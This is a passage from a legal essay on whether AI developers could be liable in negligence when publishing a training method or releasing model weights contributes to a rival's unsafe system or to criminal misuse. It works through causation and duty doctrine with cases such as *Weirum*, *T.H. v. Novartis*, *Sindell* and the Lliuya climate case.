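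If the court accepts that Lab A owed the patient a duty, she must show that a reasonable developer would have published less, later or not at all. American judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if it leaves out a precaution whose burden is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. When the precaution is not publishing, the burden includes everything people would have gained from the publication. In the running example, Lab A's method brings benefits of $20 million and adds $12 million of expected harm, so publishing was reasonable by this formula.

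The patient can make a stronger case by proposing a smaller precaution. Suppose Lab A could have left out its exact training settings, reducing the benefits to $17 million and the expected harm to $6 million. That would have cost $3 million in benefits but prevented $6 million in expected harm, so a jury could find that Lab A was careless to include them. This fits the argument of Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) that AI isn't simply open or closed, because developers and others control many separate components, each of which can be more or less open. A court would need to ask what each disclosed component added to the risk and the benefits.

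The RAND report notes that courts treat failure to take a common precaution as strong evidence of negligence. So if most labs withheld methods that could help a rival catch up, the patient could cite that as evidence against Lab A. But many labs and universities publish such methods, so the patient would struggle to identify a custom that Lab A broke. Following custom isn't a complete defence, since a jury may decide that a whole industry is careless. Choi suggests that courts might instead judge AI developers as they judge doctors, by whether they followed an established school of practice, even a minority one. Developers disagree deeply about openness, so under that standard Lab A would probably win on breach.

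The patient could also argue that Lab A should never have published. Courts sometimes find that an activity is too dangerous to carry on even with care. Ramakrishnan cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A training method that thousands of developers use safely does not fit that description. Challenging the whole activity also makes a judge more likely to rule that no duty exists, because judges doubt that a jury in one case should decide whether an entire activity is worth having.

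Her best evidence might be a memo in which Lab A's staff predicted how Lab C would react. Ramakrishnan warns that negligence law gives companies a reason not to investigate risks, because a plaintiff can later use what they find. A lab that never asks how its rivals will respond produces no such memo, though a jury may still find that it should have asked.

### Proving that the publication made the difference

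A plaintiff must show that the defendant's carelessness was more likely than not a but-for cause of the injury. If the only evidence is about the overall risk, the probability that Lab A's publication made the difference is:

Probability of causation = (risk with publication − risk without it) / risk with publication

In the running estimate, the publication raised the risk of an accident from 2 to 2.12 percent. If an accident happens, the probability that the publication caused it is therefore 0.12 / 2.12, or 5.7 percent. That probability would pass 50 percent only if the publication more than doubled the risk, to above 4 percent.

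| Evidence | Risk without publication | Risk with publication | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running estimate | 2% | 2.12% | 5.7% |
| Highest earlier estimate | 2% | 3.14% | 36% |
| Proof that Lab B needed the paper and Lab C cut its tests in response | 2% | 2.5% | 20% |
| The same proof, if cutting tests adds 2 points instead of 0.5 | 2% | 4% | 50% |

The patient loses in every row, even the last, because a 50 percent probability falls short of "more likely than not". A federal appeals court applied this kind of arithmetic under California law in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a case about a morning sickness drug. The court held that the families, who relied on statistical evidence, had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

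Evidence about the particular accident can change the result. The *Restatement* discourages courts from treating a doubled risk as a fixed requirement when plaintiffs can offer such evidence. Lab C's records might identify the fault that caused the overdoses and show that a cancelled test checked for that fault. The general figure of 0.5 points would then no longer matter. But the plaintiff would still have to connect the cancelled test with the paper. Suppose the evidence gives an 80 percent chance that Lab B could not have caught up without the paper, an 80 percent chance that Lab C would otherwise have kept the test, and a 75 percent chance that the test would have led Lab C to fix the fault. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 48 percent. Jurors seldom do this multiplication, so she might still win.

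The precaution she used to prove breach makes causation harder to prove, because she has to show that the careless part of Lab A's conduct caused the injury. If Lab A was careless only in publishing its settings, and leaving them out would have halved the added risk, the relevant increase is 0.06 points. The probability of causation then falls to 0.06 / 2.12, or 2.8 percent.

Weil has argued that such proof is often impractical even against the developer whose system did the harm, because models are opaque and it is hard to show what further testing would have prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the burden of proof when it would defeat a whole category of deserving plaintiffs. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman took twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug because of a negligent prescription and developed a rare and fatal lung disease. Judge Guido Calabresi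 held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

This rule would help the patient against Lab C, which skipped tests meant to catch dangerous faults. It would do less for her against Lab A. In *Zuchowicz*, the disease was so rare that the overdose stood out as an explanation, whereas an AI system can fail for many reasons unrelated to Lab A's paper. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court also relaxed the rules for women whose mothers had taken DES, a drug that dozens of companies made to the same formula. The women couldn't tell whose pills their mothers had taken, so the court let them recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to market share. Training methods aren't interchangeable in this way, and research papers have no obvious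 equivalent of market share.

A court could instead award damages in proportion to the probability of causation, so that Lab A would owe each patient 5.7 percent of her losses. Many states do something similar when a doctor's negligence deprives a patient of a chance of recovery. A California appeals court rejected this approach even for medical negligence in *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991).

If the publication only brought Lab C's release forward by six months, the but-for test seems too easy to pass. A later accident would probably have injured different people, so this patient can truthfully say she would have been unharmed without the paper. Courts do not accept that connection as enough. In *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough* (1899), a tram driver was speeding when a tree fell on his tram. At the legal speed he would have been somewhere else when it fell, but the Pennsylvania court refused to count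 his speed as a cause, because speeding does not make a tree more likely to fall on a tram. Section 30 of the *Restatement* takes the same approach. The patient must show that publication increased the risk of an overdose, not only that it changed who was in hospital at the time.

### Several papers and one accident

The but-for test would excuse both gunmen in Parfit's example, who shoot a man at the same time, because either bullet alone would have killed him. To avoid such results, section 27 of the *Restatement* treats each act as a factual cause if that act alone would have caused the harm at the same time.

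A comment extends the rule to acts that are sufficient only in combination. Suppose three people independently lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain, and it rolls over the edge. One person's weight would not have moved it, but any two would have been enough. Each of the three is a factual cause, although the car would have fallen without that person. In the earlier example with a threshold, ten papers each save Lab B a month, and any seven would make Lab C cut its tests. On this reasoning, each of the ten papers is a factual cause of the cut.

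Section 36 protects people whose part in such a combination is trivial, such as someone who throws a lighted match into a forest fire. Publishing one of ten papers is probably not a trivial part, but publishing one of a thousand blog posts probably is. Section 36 doesn't apply to a necessary contribution, however. If exactly seven papers came out, each author's month was needed, so none of them could escape liability by calling it small. California's standard jury instruction likewise requires a "substantial factor" that is more than remote or trivial, and it normally excludes conduct if the same harm would have happened without it.

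Section 27 doesn't cover Lab D's finished but unpublished paper, because that paper did not contribute to the accident. The patient must then satisfy the ordinary but-for test, and she may fail if Lab D's paper would have led to the same accident. When another danger would have caused harm anyway, courts have sometimes adjusted the damages instead of rejecting the claim. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), a boy fell from a bridge, grabbed a power company's wires and was electrocuted. The New Hampshire court let the claim continue, but said that the damages should reflect the death or injuries he would have suffered from the fall. By analogy, the likelihood that Lab D's paper would have led to the same accident could reduce the damages Lab A owes without eliminating its liability.

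### Which consequences count

Factual causes reach back indefinitely, so courts use proximate cause to limit which ones carry liability. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), railway guards helped a man board a moving train and knocked a package from his arms. The package contained fireworks, which exploded, and scales some distance away fell on Helen Palsgraf. New York's highest court rejected her claim by four to three. Benjamin Cardozo wrote for the majority that the guards had not been careless towards her, because nothing about the package suggested a danger to someone standing so far away. William Andrews argued in dissent that everyone owes a duty to the world at large and that courts cut off liability for reasons of convenience, policy and a rough sense of justice.

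Courts in England and elsewhere reached a similar limit through *The Wagon Mound* (1961). A ship spilled oil in Sydney Harbour, sparks from welding ignited it, and the fire damaged a wharf. On the evidence, nobody could reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. The Privy Council, a British court that then heard appeals from Australia, held that a careless person is liable only for damage of a kind that was foreseeable. Other victims of the fire later sued with different evidence and won in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1967). The judges found that a ship's engineer should have recognised a small risk of fire. There was no good reason to run that risk, because spilling the oil benefited nobody. Lab A can distinguish its position from the ship's, because publication has benefits that might justify a small risk.

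Section 29 of the *Restatement* uses a more exact test, under which people are liable only for harms that result from the risks that made their conduct careless. Suppose a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. The hunter was careless because the gun might go off, not because it was heavy, so he isn't liable for the broken toe. Similarly, if Lab A ignored only the danger of malicious software, it isn't liable for overdoses caused by a race.

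If the patient instead persuades the jury that Lab A was careless because Lab C would predictably hurry, her injury is the kind of harm that made the publication careless. Lab C's free choice doesn't change this, because Section 34 applies the same test to intervening acts. A later wrong by someone else does not protect a defendant whose conduct was careless because it might provoke or permit that wrong. The patient would still have difficulty proving breach, because she must show that the danger of a race was serious enough to make publishing unreasonable.

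Sometimes no single risk is enough to make a publication careless. Suppose publishing creates $12 million of expected harm from a race and $15 million from direct misuse, against benefits of $20 million. Publishing is unreasonable only because the two risks together exceed the benefits. Section 29 has no formula for this case, but a jury could reasonably include harm from the race in the scope of liability, because that risk was part of the reason the publication was careless.

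### When foreseeability is not enough

The United States Supreme Court has taken a stricter view of proximate cause under several federal statutes. *Holmes v. Securities Investor Protection Corporation* (1992) concerned RICO, a law against organised crime that lets victims sue for triple damages. A group had allegedly manipulated share prices, and two brokerage firms collapsed when the scheme failed. An organisation that protects brokers' customers had to pay those customers, and it sued the group. The court rejected the claim because it read RICO to require "some direct relation" between the misconduct and the injury.

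Competition was one of the intervening steps in *Anza v. Ideal Steel Supply* (2006). A steel dealer allegedly failed to charge some customers sales tax, lied about it to the state and used the savings to undercut a rival. The rival lost its case because the state was the direct victim of the fraud, and because the dealer could have cut its prices, and the rival could have lost sales, for other reasons. In *Hemi Group v. City of New York* (2010), an online cigarette seller failed to report its customers to the state, so the city couldn't collect tax from them. The court rejected the city's claim, and four justices reasoned that the loss depended on the customers' own decision not to pay and that foreseeability was not the test. *Bank of America v. Miami* (2017) involved a law against housing discrimination. Miami said that discriminatory loans had led to foreclosures, which reduced its tax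 revenue. The court held that foreseeability alone wasn't enough, and sent the case back for lower courts to decide how direct the link to the loss had to be.

A judge who applied these decisions to Lab A would probably dismiss the case. Its paper affected the patient only through Lab B's progress and Lab C's reaction, and Lab C might have hurried for many other reasons. But the decisions interpret federal statutes and don't bind a state court hearing an ordinary negligence claim. They also concern financial losses, and courts have always limited liability for those more tightly than for bodily injury. One of the main reasons given in *Holmes* was that more direct victims could sue. That reason doesn't apply here, because no one was harmed more directly than the overdosed patients. The remaining argument is that Lab A's contribution is hard to separate from everything else that influenced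 Lab C, but the patient already faces that difficulty when she tries to prove factual cause.

### English law on other people's wrongs

An English court would probably focus more on whether Lab A had any responsibility for what Lab C did. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), boys from a youth prison escaped from their guards on an island, took a yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the guards could owe the damaged yacht's owner a duty of care, because they had control over the boys and stealing a boat was an obvious way off the island. Lord Reid said that the original wrongdoer is responsible for the results of a third party's act only if that act was very likely. In the running estimate, Lab A's publication had only a 24 percent chance of making Lab C cut its tests.

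*Smith v Littlewoods* (1987) shows how reluctant judges are to go further. Littlewoods owned an empty cinema in Scotland. Youths broke in and started a fire that spread to neighbouring buildings. The company was not liable because it didn't know that anyone had been lighting fires there and had no particular reason to expect it. Lord Goff explained that people have no general duty to prevent others from deliberately causing damage. He allowed exceptions, such as when the defendant has taken responsibility for the victim, controls the wrongdoer, or creates a source of danger that others may set off. Lab A has no control over Lab C and has promised the patient nothing. Dangerous weights might count as such a source of danger, but it would be hard to argue that a paper does because it makes another company more competitive.

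The patient would answer that Lab A published the method, so her complaint is about something it did rather than something it failed to prevent. English judges treat acts more severely than omissions. In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018), police officers tried to arrest a suspected drug dealer in a busy street, and the struggle knocked over an elderly passer-by. The Supreme Court held the police liable because they had created the danger and could foresee that the man would resist. But the resistance and the injury in that case followed within moments. Lab A has a much stronger argument than the police did that the reaction, here Lab C's, was too uncertain, unless Lab A had specific information that Lab C was about to abandon its tests.

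### When someone misuses released weights

The claim is much stronger if Lab A releases model weights and a criminal uses them to attack a hospital's computers. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey find that most American courts would hold a defendant liable for negligently enabling someone else to cause harm if that was reasonably foreseeable. Companies and researchers openly discuss the misuse of AI, and several leading developers take precautions against it, so Lab A would find it harder to call such an attack unforeseeable. But many of the feared kinds of misuse have never happened. Some courts also require the misuse to have been especially foreseeable, and others refuse to hold suppliers liable even for foreseeable misuse, as some have in gun cases. The authors therefore expect results to differ between states.

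Ramakrishnan explains that releasing a model's weights exposes a developer to more liability than offering access through a website, because the developer can no longer watch for suspicious requests, suspend accounts or repair faults it discovers later. He cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008) as a precedent for liability. In that case, Florida's Supreme Court recognised that a laboratory holding anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. Releasing weights, like failing to prevent a theft, gives outsiders control of something dangerous, although the release is deliberate.

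Ramakrishnan's defence of open release bears on breach. Outside researchers often need the weights to study how a model works, and released models can reduce the power of a few large companies. He also expects dangerous capabilities to become widespread, at which point releasing a model that can attack computer systems may help defenders more than attackers. He thinks a negligence rule can take account of these benefits, whereas strict liability can't. He adds that if Lab A gave the model away without any commercial motive, the special rules of product liability would almost certainly not apply, but negligence would.

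Factual cause is also easier to prove in principle. Suppose the chance of a successful attack was 0.1 percent without the weights and 0.5 percent with them. The probability that the weights made the difference is then 0.4 / 0.5, or 80 percent, compared with 5.7 percent in the three-lab example. In practice, the victim must first find out which model the attacker used. A company that offers its model through a website may have logs showing this, but a developer has no such record when someone runs downloaded weights at home. Ramakrishnan points out that requiring proof of causation can therefore favour the riskier form of release.

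Modifications to the model also complicate the claim. Choi writes that courts have sometimes treated malicious hijacking as foreseeable, but that a developer has a better defence if outsiders retrained the model and it now behaves very differently. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that responsibility may also be divided among the model's maker, a cloud provider, the company that customised the system and the user, and that open models make the division harder. Even so, the attacker used something that Lab A supplied, whereas Lab C's engineers may never have read Lab A's paper.

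### How much of Weil's conclusion is law

Weil puts harm from acceleration among the cases where there is "clearly no proximate cause", which is more certain than the doctrine allows. Under sections 29 and 34, an accident caused by haste is within the scope of Lab A's liability if the publication was careless because of the danger of haste. A court could still reject the claim because the connection is too indirect, as the Supreme Court does under RICO, but it would be choosing the stricter of two approaches.

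Factual cause is the stronger legal ground for his conclusion. The arithmetic largely supports his claim that holding the first lab liable would not be "feasible", because a publication that raises a risk from 2 to 2.12 percent fails the ordinary legal test by a wide margin. But the rules on factual cause do not exclude acceleration as such, and different evidence could change the result. The patient could prove factual cause if internal messages showed that Lab C dropped a particular test because of Lab B's progress, and that test would have caught the fault.

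Whether liability would be "appropriate" is a policy question, which courts can answer by ruling that no duty exists. Weil's general principle that those who create a risk should pay for it does not by itself excuse Lab A from paying for the $12 million of expected harm it adds. One reason to excuse it is that Lab C already has to pay. If cutting tests adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk of a $10 billion accident, Lab C faces an extra $50 million in expected damages and should hurry only if it expects to gain more than that. Lab C's liability doesn't remove the problem entirely, because part of its gain may be business taken from Lab B, which doesn't benefit society.

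The argument is weakest when Lab C can't pay. If it has $1 billion in assets, it can lose at most $1 billion, and the extra risk costs it only $5 million in expectation. Victims then have the most reason to look for a second defendant, whose liability can be severe. In California, each defendant responsible for an injury can owe all of the victim's economic losses, whatever its share of the fault, but owes only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. Suppose a jury finds Lab A 5 percent at fault and awards the patient $1 million for medical costs and lost earnings and another $1 million for pain. If Lab C is bankrupt, she could collect $1.05 million from Lab A.

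## Court decisions that reach further down the causal chain

The overdosed patient's lawyer would look for cases in which a court held a defendant responsible for harm that someone else inflicted. Several exist, and a few resemble the three-lab example closely enough to compare with it.

### A radio contest that set listeners racing

Her best precedent in California concerns a radio contest that rewarded speed. In July 1970 KHJ, the Los Angeles station with the largest teenage audience, sent a disc jockey called The Real Don Steele around the city and told listeners where he was heading. The first person to find him and meet a condition won a small cash prize. Two teenagers who didn't know each other arrived too late at one stop, and each decided to follow Steele's car to the next. They raced to stay close to him at up to 80 miles an hour while the station announced that he was on his way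 to Thousand Oaks. One of them forced a third car onto the central divider, where it overturned and killed its driver.

A jury awarded the man's wife and children $300,000 against the station and one of the teenagers. The California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the verdict against the station in *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc.* (1975). Justice Mosk explained that the teenagers' recklessness did not protect the station, because the broadcast had created that danger. Steele had noticed cars following him before, so the station could have foreseen a chase even though nobody had yet been hurt. It could also have entertained its listeners with a contest that didn't involve driving fast.

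KHJ resembled Lab A in one important way. It did not cause the crash directly, but it gave two other parties a reason to compete, and their competition killed a third person. The station warned that a ruling against it would make shops liable whenever customers hurt someone in the rush to a "while-they-last" sale. Mosk answered that haste at a sale is an incidental result of scarcity, whereas KHJ had set out to create a "competitive scramble" and kept urging people on by radio.

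An ordinary research paper is more like the sale, because Lab A offers no reward for being first and Lab C's hurry results from normal competition. Lab C also has months to think and a staff to advise it, while the teenagers were making decisions while driving.

Lab A could put itself in KHJ's position by attaching a contest to the paper. Suppose it offers $50 million to the first company to build a drug-dosing system with the paper's method and install it in 100 hospitals. Lab A requires no evidence of testing and publishes a weekly ranking of the contenders. When the ranking shows Lab B about to win, Lab C skips its last tests. *Weirum* would then apply almost directly, and the patient could point out that Lab A could easily have made the prize conditional on testing.

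The station also argued that freedom of speech protected it, but the court rejected this in a few lines. Judges have taken that defence more seriously when the defendant merely inspired someone. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy cites a 2003 Pennsylvania case in which the defence defeated a claim that the film *The Fast and the Furious* had led a viewer to race and crash his car. A paper that describes a useful method is more like the film than the contest.

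### A warning label that competitors had to copy

In 2007 doctors gave a pregnant woman terbutaline to prevent premature labour. Her twins had developmental delays and were later diagnosed with autism. The family claimed that the drug had harmed the children's brains before birth and that its label should have warned of this risk. Other companies had made the pills, which were generic copies of the brand-name drug Brethine. The family nevertheless sued Novartis, which had sold Brethine until 2001 and then transferred the rights to another company.

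The California Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed in *T.H. v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corporation* (2017). Federal law requires a generic drug to carry the same label as the brand-name version, and only the brand-name company can strengthen a warning without waiting for official approval. Novartis therefore knew that any omission from its own label would appear on every copy. A duty to users of the copies would require nothing extra of Novartis, because it already had to warn its own customers. Nobody else had much incentive to correct the label either, because the United States Supreme Court had ruled in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) that patients can't sue generic manufacturers over a label that federal law forbids the manufacturers to change.

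All seven justices agreed that a brand-name company owes a duty to people who take generic copies. They divided over whether Novartis could still be liable for injuries years after it gave up the drug. At the Lectern's *4-3 drug liability opinion might be a rehearing candidate* (2017) notes that a temporary justice was in the majority. The court decided only that a duty could exist, so the family still had to prove that the missing warning caused the children's injuries.

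The court contrasted Novartis with the defendants in *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), who had made valves and pumps for warships. A sailor died of a cancer caused by asbestos, and his family argued that the companies should have warned him about asbestos in replacement parts sold by others. The family lost because the defendants had no control over those parts. Lab A is in much the same position, since it can't tell Lab C what to build or how to test it, and the fault that caused the overdoses didn't come from Lab A's paper.

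For *T.H.* to apply, a rival would have to reproduce something defective that only Lab A could correct. This might happen if a regulator required every hospital system to carry Lab A's safety instructions word for word and the instructions left out a known danger. Releasing weights partly meets this condition, because a company that builds on a model also copies its hidden faults. But the company can test the model, retrain it or choose another one, while a generic manufacturer can't change its label on its own. That difference would matter a lot, since the California Supreme Court acknowledged that it might have to reconsider the duty if regulators ever let generic manufacturers change their own warnings.

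The family also relied on an older rule about false information. In *Randi W. v. Muroc* (1997), the same court had held that a school district could be liable for a misleading letter recommending a former employee, who then molested a student at his next school. Lab A could face a similar claim if its paper falsely reported that a method had passed safety tests, and another company relied on the report and hurt someone. In the three-lab example, however, the paper is accurate, and the complaint against Lab A is that it published a method that works.

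### How other courts responded

Lawyers call the theory behind *T.H.* innovator liability, and most American courts have rejected it. Drug and Device Law Blog's *Innovator Liability at 100* (2014), written from the drug industry's side, marked the hundredth decision against it. The California court was not persuaded by the number, because most of these decisions came from federal judges who were predicting what a state's courts would do and were reluctant to expand the law. The court in the leading case, from 1994, had also wrongly assumed that generic manufacturers could strengthen their own warnings.

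State courts and legislatures have resisted the theory as well. Alabama's highest court accepted it in 2013, but Butler Snow (2016), a law firm, reports that the legislature soon undid the decision. West Virginia's highest court rejected the theory in May 2018, according to Arnold & Porter's *West Virginia High Court Reaffirms Traditional Limits on Innovator Liability* (2018), although the vote was only three to two (West Virginia Record, *Supreme Court declines to expand West Virginia's products liability law*). Faegre Drinker's *Brand-Name Manufacturers Could Be Liable for Generic Drug Injuries* (2018) counted California, Vermont, Illinois and Massachusetts as states that had accepted it. That count is generous, because the Vermont and Illinois decisions that the California court cited came from federal trial judges. If most courts reject liability when federal law forces a competitor to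 copy the defendant's words, they are unlikely to impose it when a competitor reads a paper and chooses how to respond.

Massachusetts took a middle course. Brian Rafferty took a generic drug for an enlarged prostate and suffered sexual side effects that continued after he stopped. The label, which matched the one on Merck's brand-name version, said that such effects would go away. He alleged that Merck had already changed its label in Sweden, Britain and Italy to warn that they might persist. In *Rafferty v. Merck & Co., Inc* (2018), Chief Justice Gants ruled that Merck was not liable for carelessness alone. He reasoned that generic manufacturers take about 90 percent of the market once a patent expires, so Merck would be paying for injuries from a product it hardly sells any more, which might discourage research. But he held that Merck owed Rafferty a narrower duty not to recklessly ignore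 an unreasonable risk of death or grave injury from the drug. He called this kind of duty an "irreducible minimum" that public policy can't remove.

Judges worried about discouraging AI research might find this compromise attractive, because it would protect a lab that misjudges a risk but not one that knowingly ignores a grave danger. Recklessness in Massachusetts requires a high probability of substantial harm, so publishing a paper that raises the risk of an accident by 0.12 percentage points would not be reckless. A lab would be more likely to be held liable if it released weights after its own testers had shown that amateurs could use them to shut down hospital equipment. Even then, *Rafferty* would not fully settle the question, because Gants imposed the duty on a company that controlled the harmful product's label.

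California's highest court has since shown that it doesn't read *T.H.* as a general licence to extend liability further down the causal chain. Gilead sold the HIV drug TDF while it studied another, TAF. Patients say Gilead knew TAF was safer after a two-week trial with 30 people. It stopped developing TAF in 2004, resumed in 2010 and brought it to market in 2015. Patients with kidney, bone and tooth injuries from TDF sued Gilead for the delay, which they said was meant to maximise profits. In *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026), Justice Groban held for the court that Gilead owed them no duty. Whether the delay harmed anyone depended on later trial results, the drug regulator's decision and individual doctors' choices. The court also feared that companies would avoid early studies if plaintiffs could later use the results against them.

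Lab A could make the same argument about Lab B's engineers, Lab C's managers and the hospital that bought the system. The patient would reply that Lab A did something, whereas Gilead's critics complained about a drug that Gilead had not yet finished. She would have more difficulty with another part of the opinion, where Groban repeated that a judge must decide whether a duty exists for a whole category of conduct, without regard to one defendant's motives. The court in *Weirum* had described duty as a case-by-case decision, but a judge today would ask whether AI developers in general should owe a duty to people whom their competitors' systems injure. A memo in which Lab A's staff predicted Lab C's panic would become relevant only if the answer was yes.

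### Drivers who race each other

The patient might also compare the AI companies to drivers racing on a public road. In a Delaware case, two teenagers, Robert Race and Ronald Bierczynski, drove down a hill almost side by side at more than twice the speed limit of 25 miles an hour. Race lost control, slid about 300 feet and hit a stationary car carrying a man and his daughter. Bierczynski stayed in his own lane and stopped about 35 feet from the collision.

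In *Bierczynski v. Rogers* (1968), Justice Herrmann explained that both drivers were liable because everyone who takes part in a race on the highway has "induced and encouraged" the others' dangerous driving. The two boys denied racing, and there was no evidence of a spoken agreement, but the jury could infer from the way they drove that they were competing. According to Herrmann, it would have been enough if Bierczynski had deliberately kept up his speed to stop the other driver, Race, from passing.

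That last point sounds like Lab C, which hurries to stop Lab B from overtaking it. If both companies were knowingly skipping tests to beat each other, someone harmed by one could argue that the other had encouraged its carelessness. This would be hard to argue mainly because racing on a public road is careless in itself, whereas competing to build a better product is lawful and usually desirable. The plaintiff would have to show that the companies were competing through carelessness, for example that each cut tests in response to the other's cuts.

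The comparison applies to Lab A only if it joined in. A company that publishes a method and tests its own systems properly is more like someone who sells a driver a faster engine. Lab B would be a more natural defendant, but in the original example it only caught up, and it may have tested its own model carefully.

Justice Duffy's opinion in *Wyatt v. Clendaniel* (1974) shows why it matters whether there was a race. A driver admitted he had been careless, but a jury found that his carelessness had not caused a fatal accident. The trial judge overruled the jury because the driver had passed another vehicle at excessive speed. Delaware's Supreme Court instead ordered a new trial so that a jury could properly consider whether there had been a race. Without a race, a careless driver isn't responsible for another driver's crash just because both were speeding on the same road. Likewise, a lab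 that had cut its tests for its own reasons would not be liable for an accident caused by another lab's system.

### Many small contributors

When many companies contribute to a danger, a court may make each pay for only part of the harm. Under the market-share rule in *Sindell*, a woman harmed by the drug DES, which her mother had taken, could sue manufacturers that together had held a substantial share of the market. Each then had to pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it hadn't made the pills her mother took.

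Suppose a manufacturer with 10 percent of the market is sued by 1,000 women, each with losses of $1 million. It pays each of them $100,000, or $100 million in total. If its pills were as dangerous as other manufacturers' pills, they injured about 100 of the women and caused about $100 million in losses. The manufacturer therefore pays roughly what it should, although most of the money goes to women its own pills did not injure.

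This reasoning doesn't much help the overdosed patient. In *Sindell*, some manufacturer's pills had certainly caused each injury, but it was unclear which manufacturer's. The patient knows which paper she is complaining about but can't show that it made any difference.

A victim of direct misuse might have a better chance of recovering damages. A criminal might, for example, attack a hospital with one of four similar open-weight models and delete the evidence of which one it was. A court could in theory make a developer whose model accounted for 40 percent of the downloads pay 40 percent of the damages. But downloads are a poor measure of danger, because some models have safeguards that are harder to remove and some popular models are of little use to criminals. The hospital would also have to show that releasing the models was careless, since using market share only gets around the need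 to identify which model was used.

In climate litigation, emitters' contributions to the harm are interchangeable. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in Huaraz, Peru, below a lake swollen by melting glaciers. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German energy company that had never operated in Peru. He wanted it to pay 0.47 percent of the cost of flood protection, or about €17,000, because researchers had attributed that share of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions to RWE.

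On 28 May 2025, after hearing evidence, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed the claim because it found no sufficient threat to Lliuya's property. Its experts estimated a roughly 1 percent chance that a flood would reach the house within 30 years, and expected the water to be too shallow and slow to endanger the building. However, the judges accepted in principle that a large emitter could have to pay its share of the cost of preventing such damage. They said that neither the distance between Germany and Peru nor the number of other emitters would defeat the claim. Since Lliuya lost, these statements did not decide the case, and other courts are free to disagree with them.

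The German claim rested on section 1004 of the Civil Code, which lets an owner demand that whoever is responsible for an interference with property remove or stop it, even if that person was not negligent. A court that applied the same approach to AI would not need to decide whether publishing was reasonable, but it would still need to connect the publication to a sufficiently definite danger and work out Lab A's share.

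The comparison fails because a judge couldn't fairly calculate a research publisher's percentage share. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, and RWE's emissions can be estimated from the fuel it burned. Nobody has a comparable unit for research. One paper may save a rival six months while another may save it no time, and the estimates of expected harm in the three-lab example differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

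### How far ahead officials must look

Two recent decisions about oil show how differently judges can treat consequences that depend on what other people do. They concern what officials must study before approving a project. Neither made anyone pay for harm, so the patient couldn't base her claim on either.

In *Finch v Surrey County Council* (2024), a local resident challenged permission for more oil wells at Horse Hill, near Gatwick Airport. The environmental assessment counted about 140,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases from the site but left out more than 10 million tonnes from burning the refined oil elsewhere. The UK Supreme Court held, by three to two, that the council had acted unlawfully by approving the project without an assessment of those emissions. Lord Leggatt reasoned that the oil would inevitably be burned, and that anyone could estimate the emissions from the amount extracted.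 It made no difference that the burning would happen somewhere else, or that other companies would refine the oil first.

He contrasted oil with steel, which manufacturers can turn into many different products, so nobody can say at the steelworks what it will become or how much pollution those products will cause. He also rejected the oil industry's version of the replaceability argument, that leaving oil in the ground in one place leads to equal production elsewhere.

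The US Supreme Court took a narrower view of indirect effects in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, one day after the German judgment in Lliuya's case. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. A lower court ruled that the board had not adequately studied the extra drilling the railway would encourage or the pollution from Gulf Coast refineries. All eight participating justices voted to reverse that decision. Brett Kavanaugh wrote for five of them that the board did not have to study the effects of projects separate in time or place from the railway, even if those effects were foreseeable. He reasoned that other people would decide whether to build and run those projects, and that the board had no power to regulate them. He also told judges to defer to officials' reasonable choices about how far a review should extend.

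Suppose an official had to assess a planned release of model weights under rules like these. Some people will almost inevitably download the weights and remove the safeguards, so the reasoning in *Finch* would favour including what they can then do with the model. Under the American approach, the official could leave out new systems that other companies build in response, because those are separate projects.

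Even the British approach would probably not extend to Lab C. A training method resembles steel more than oil, since companies can use it to build many things, some safer than what they replace. In the running estimate, there was only a 24 percent chance that the publication would make Lab C cut its tests. That is high enough for a careful publisher to consider, but the cuts were far from inevitable.

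### Which of these features an AI publication has

| Feature that supported responsibility | Where it mattered | A paper on a training method | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over what reached the victim | *T.H.* and *Rafferty* | No | Over the original model, but not over later changes |
| An invitation to race | *Weirum* and *Bierczynski* | Only if the publisher runs a contest or joins in a dangerous one | The same |
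| Compelled copying | *T.H.* and *Rafferty* | No | Partly, because copies inherit faults but users can alter them |
| A measurable share | *Sindell* and Lliuya's case | No | Perhaps, if similar models are involved and downloads reflect their danger |

An ordinary methods paper therefore has none of the features that allowed courts to look beyond the person who directly caused the harm. Released weights partly share some of those features, which fits Weil's view that direct misuse is a more promising basis for liability than acceleration.

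But a plaintiff doesn't need all four. KHJ had no control over the two teenagers, and its share of the harm couldn't be measured scientifically. It was liable because it had made speed the point of the game. So if a lab is accused of starting a race, what it says and offers around the publication could matter more in court than the technical content. The patient has a weak case against a lab that posts its method with a plain description of the results. Her case is stronger if the lab dares its competitors to match those results by the end of the month and pays the first to succeed.

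## Liability for helping others, and the legal protection of publication

The overdosed patient can also sue Lab A for aiding and abetting Lab C. This is a form of secondary liability, meaning liability for helping or encouraging someone else's wrong. She would have to prove less about causation, because help can be substantial even if the wrongdoer could have managed without it, but much more about what Lab A knew. Whichever claim she brings, Lab A can argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects its paper as speech.

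### What counts as aiding and abetting

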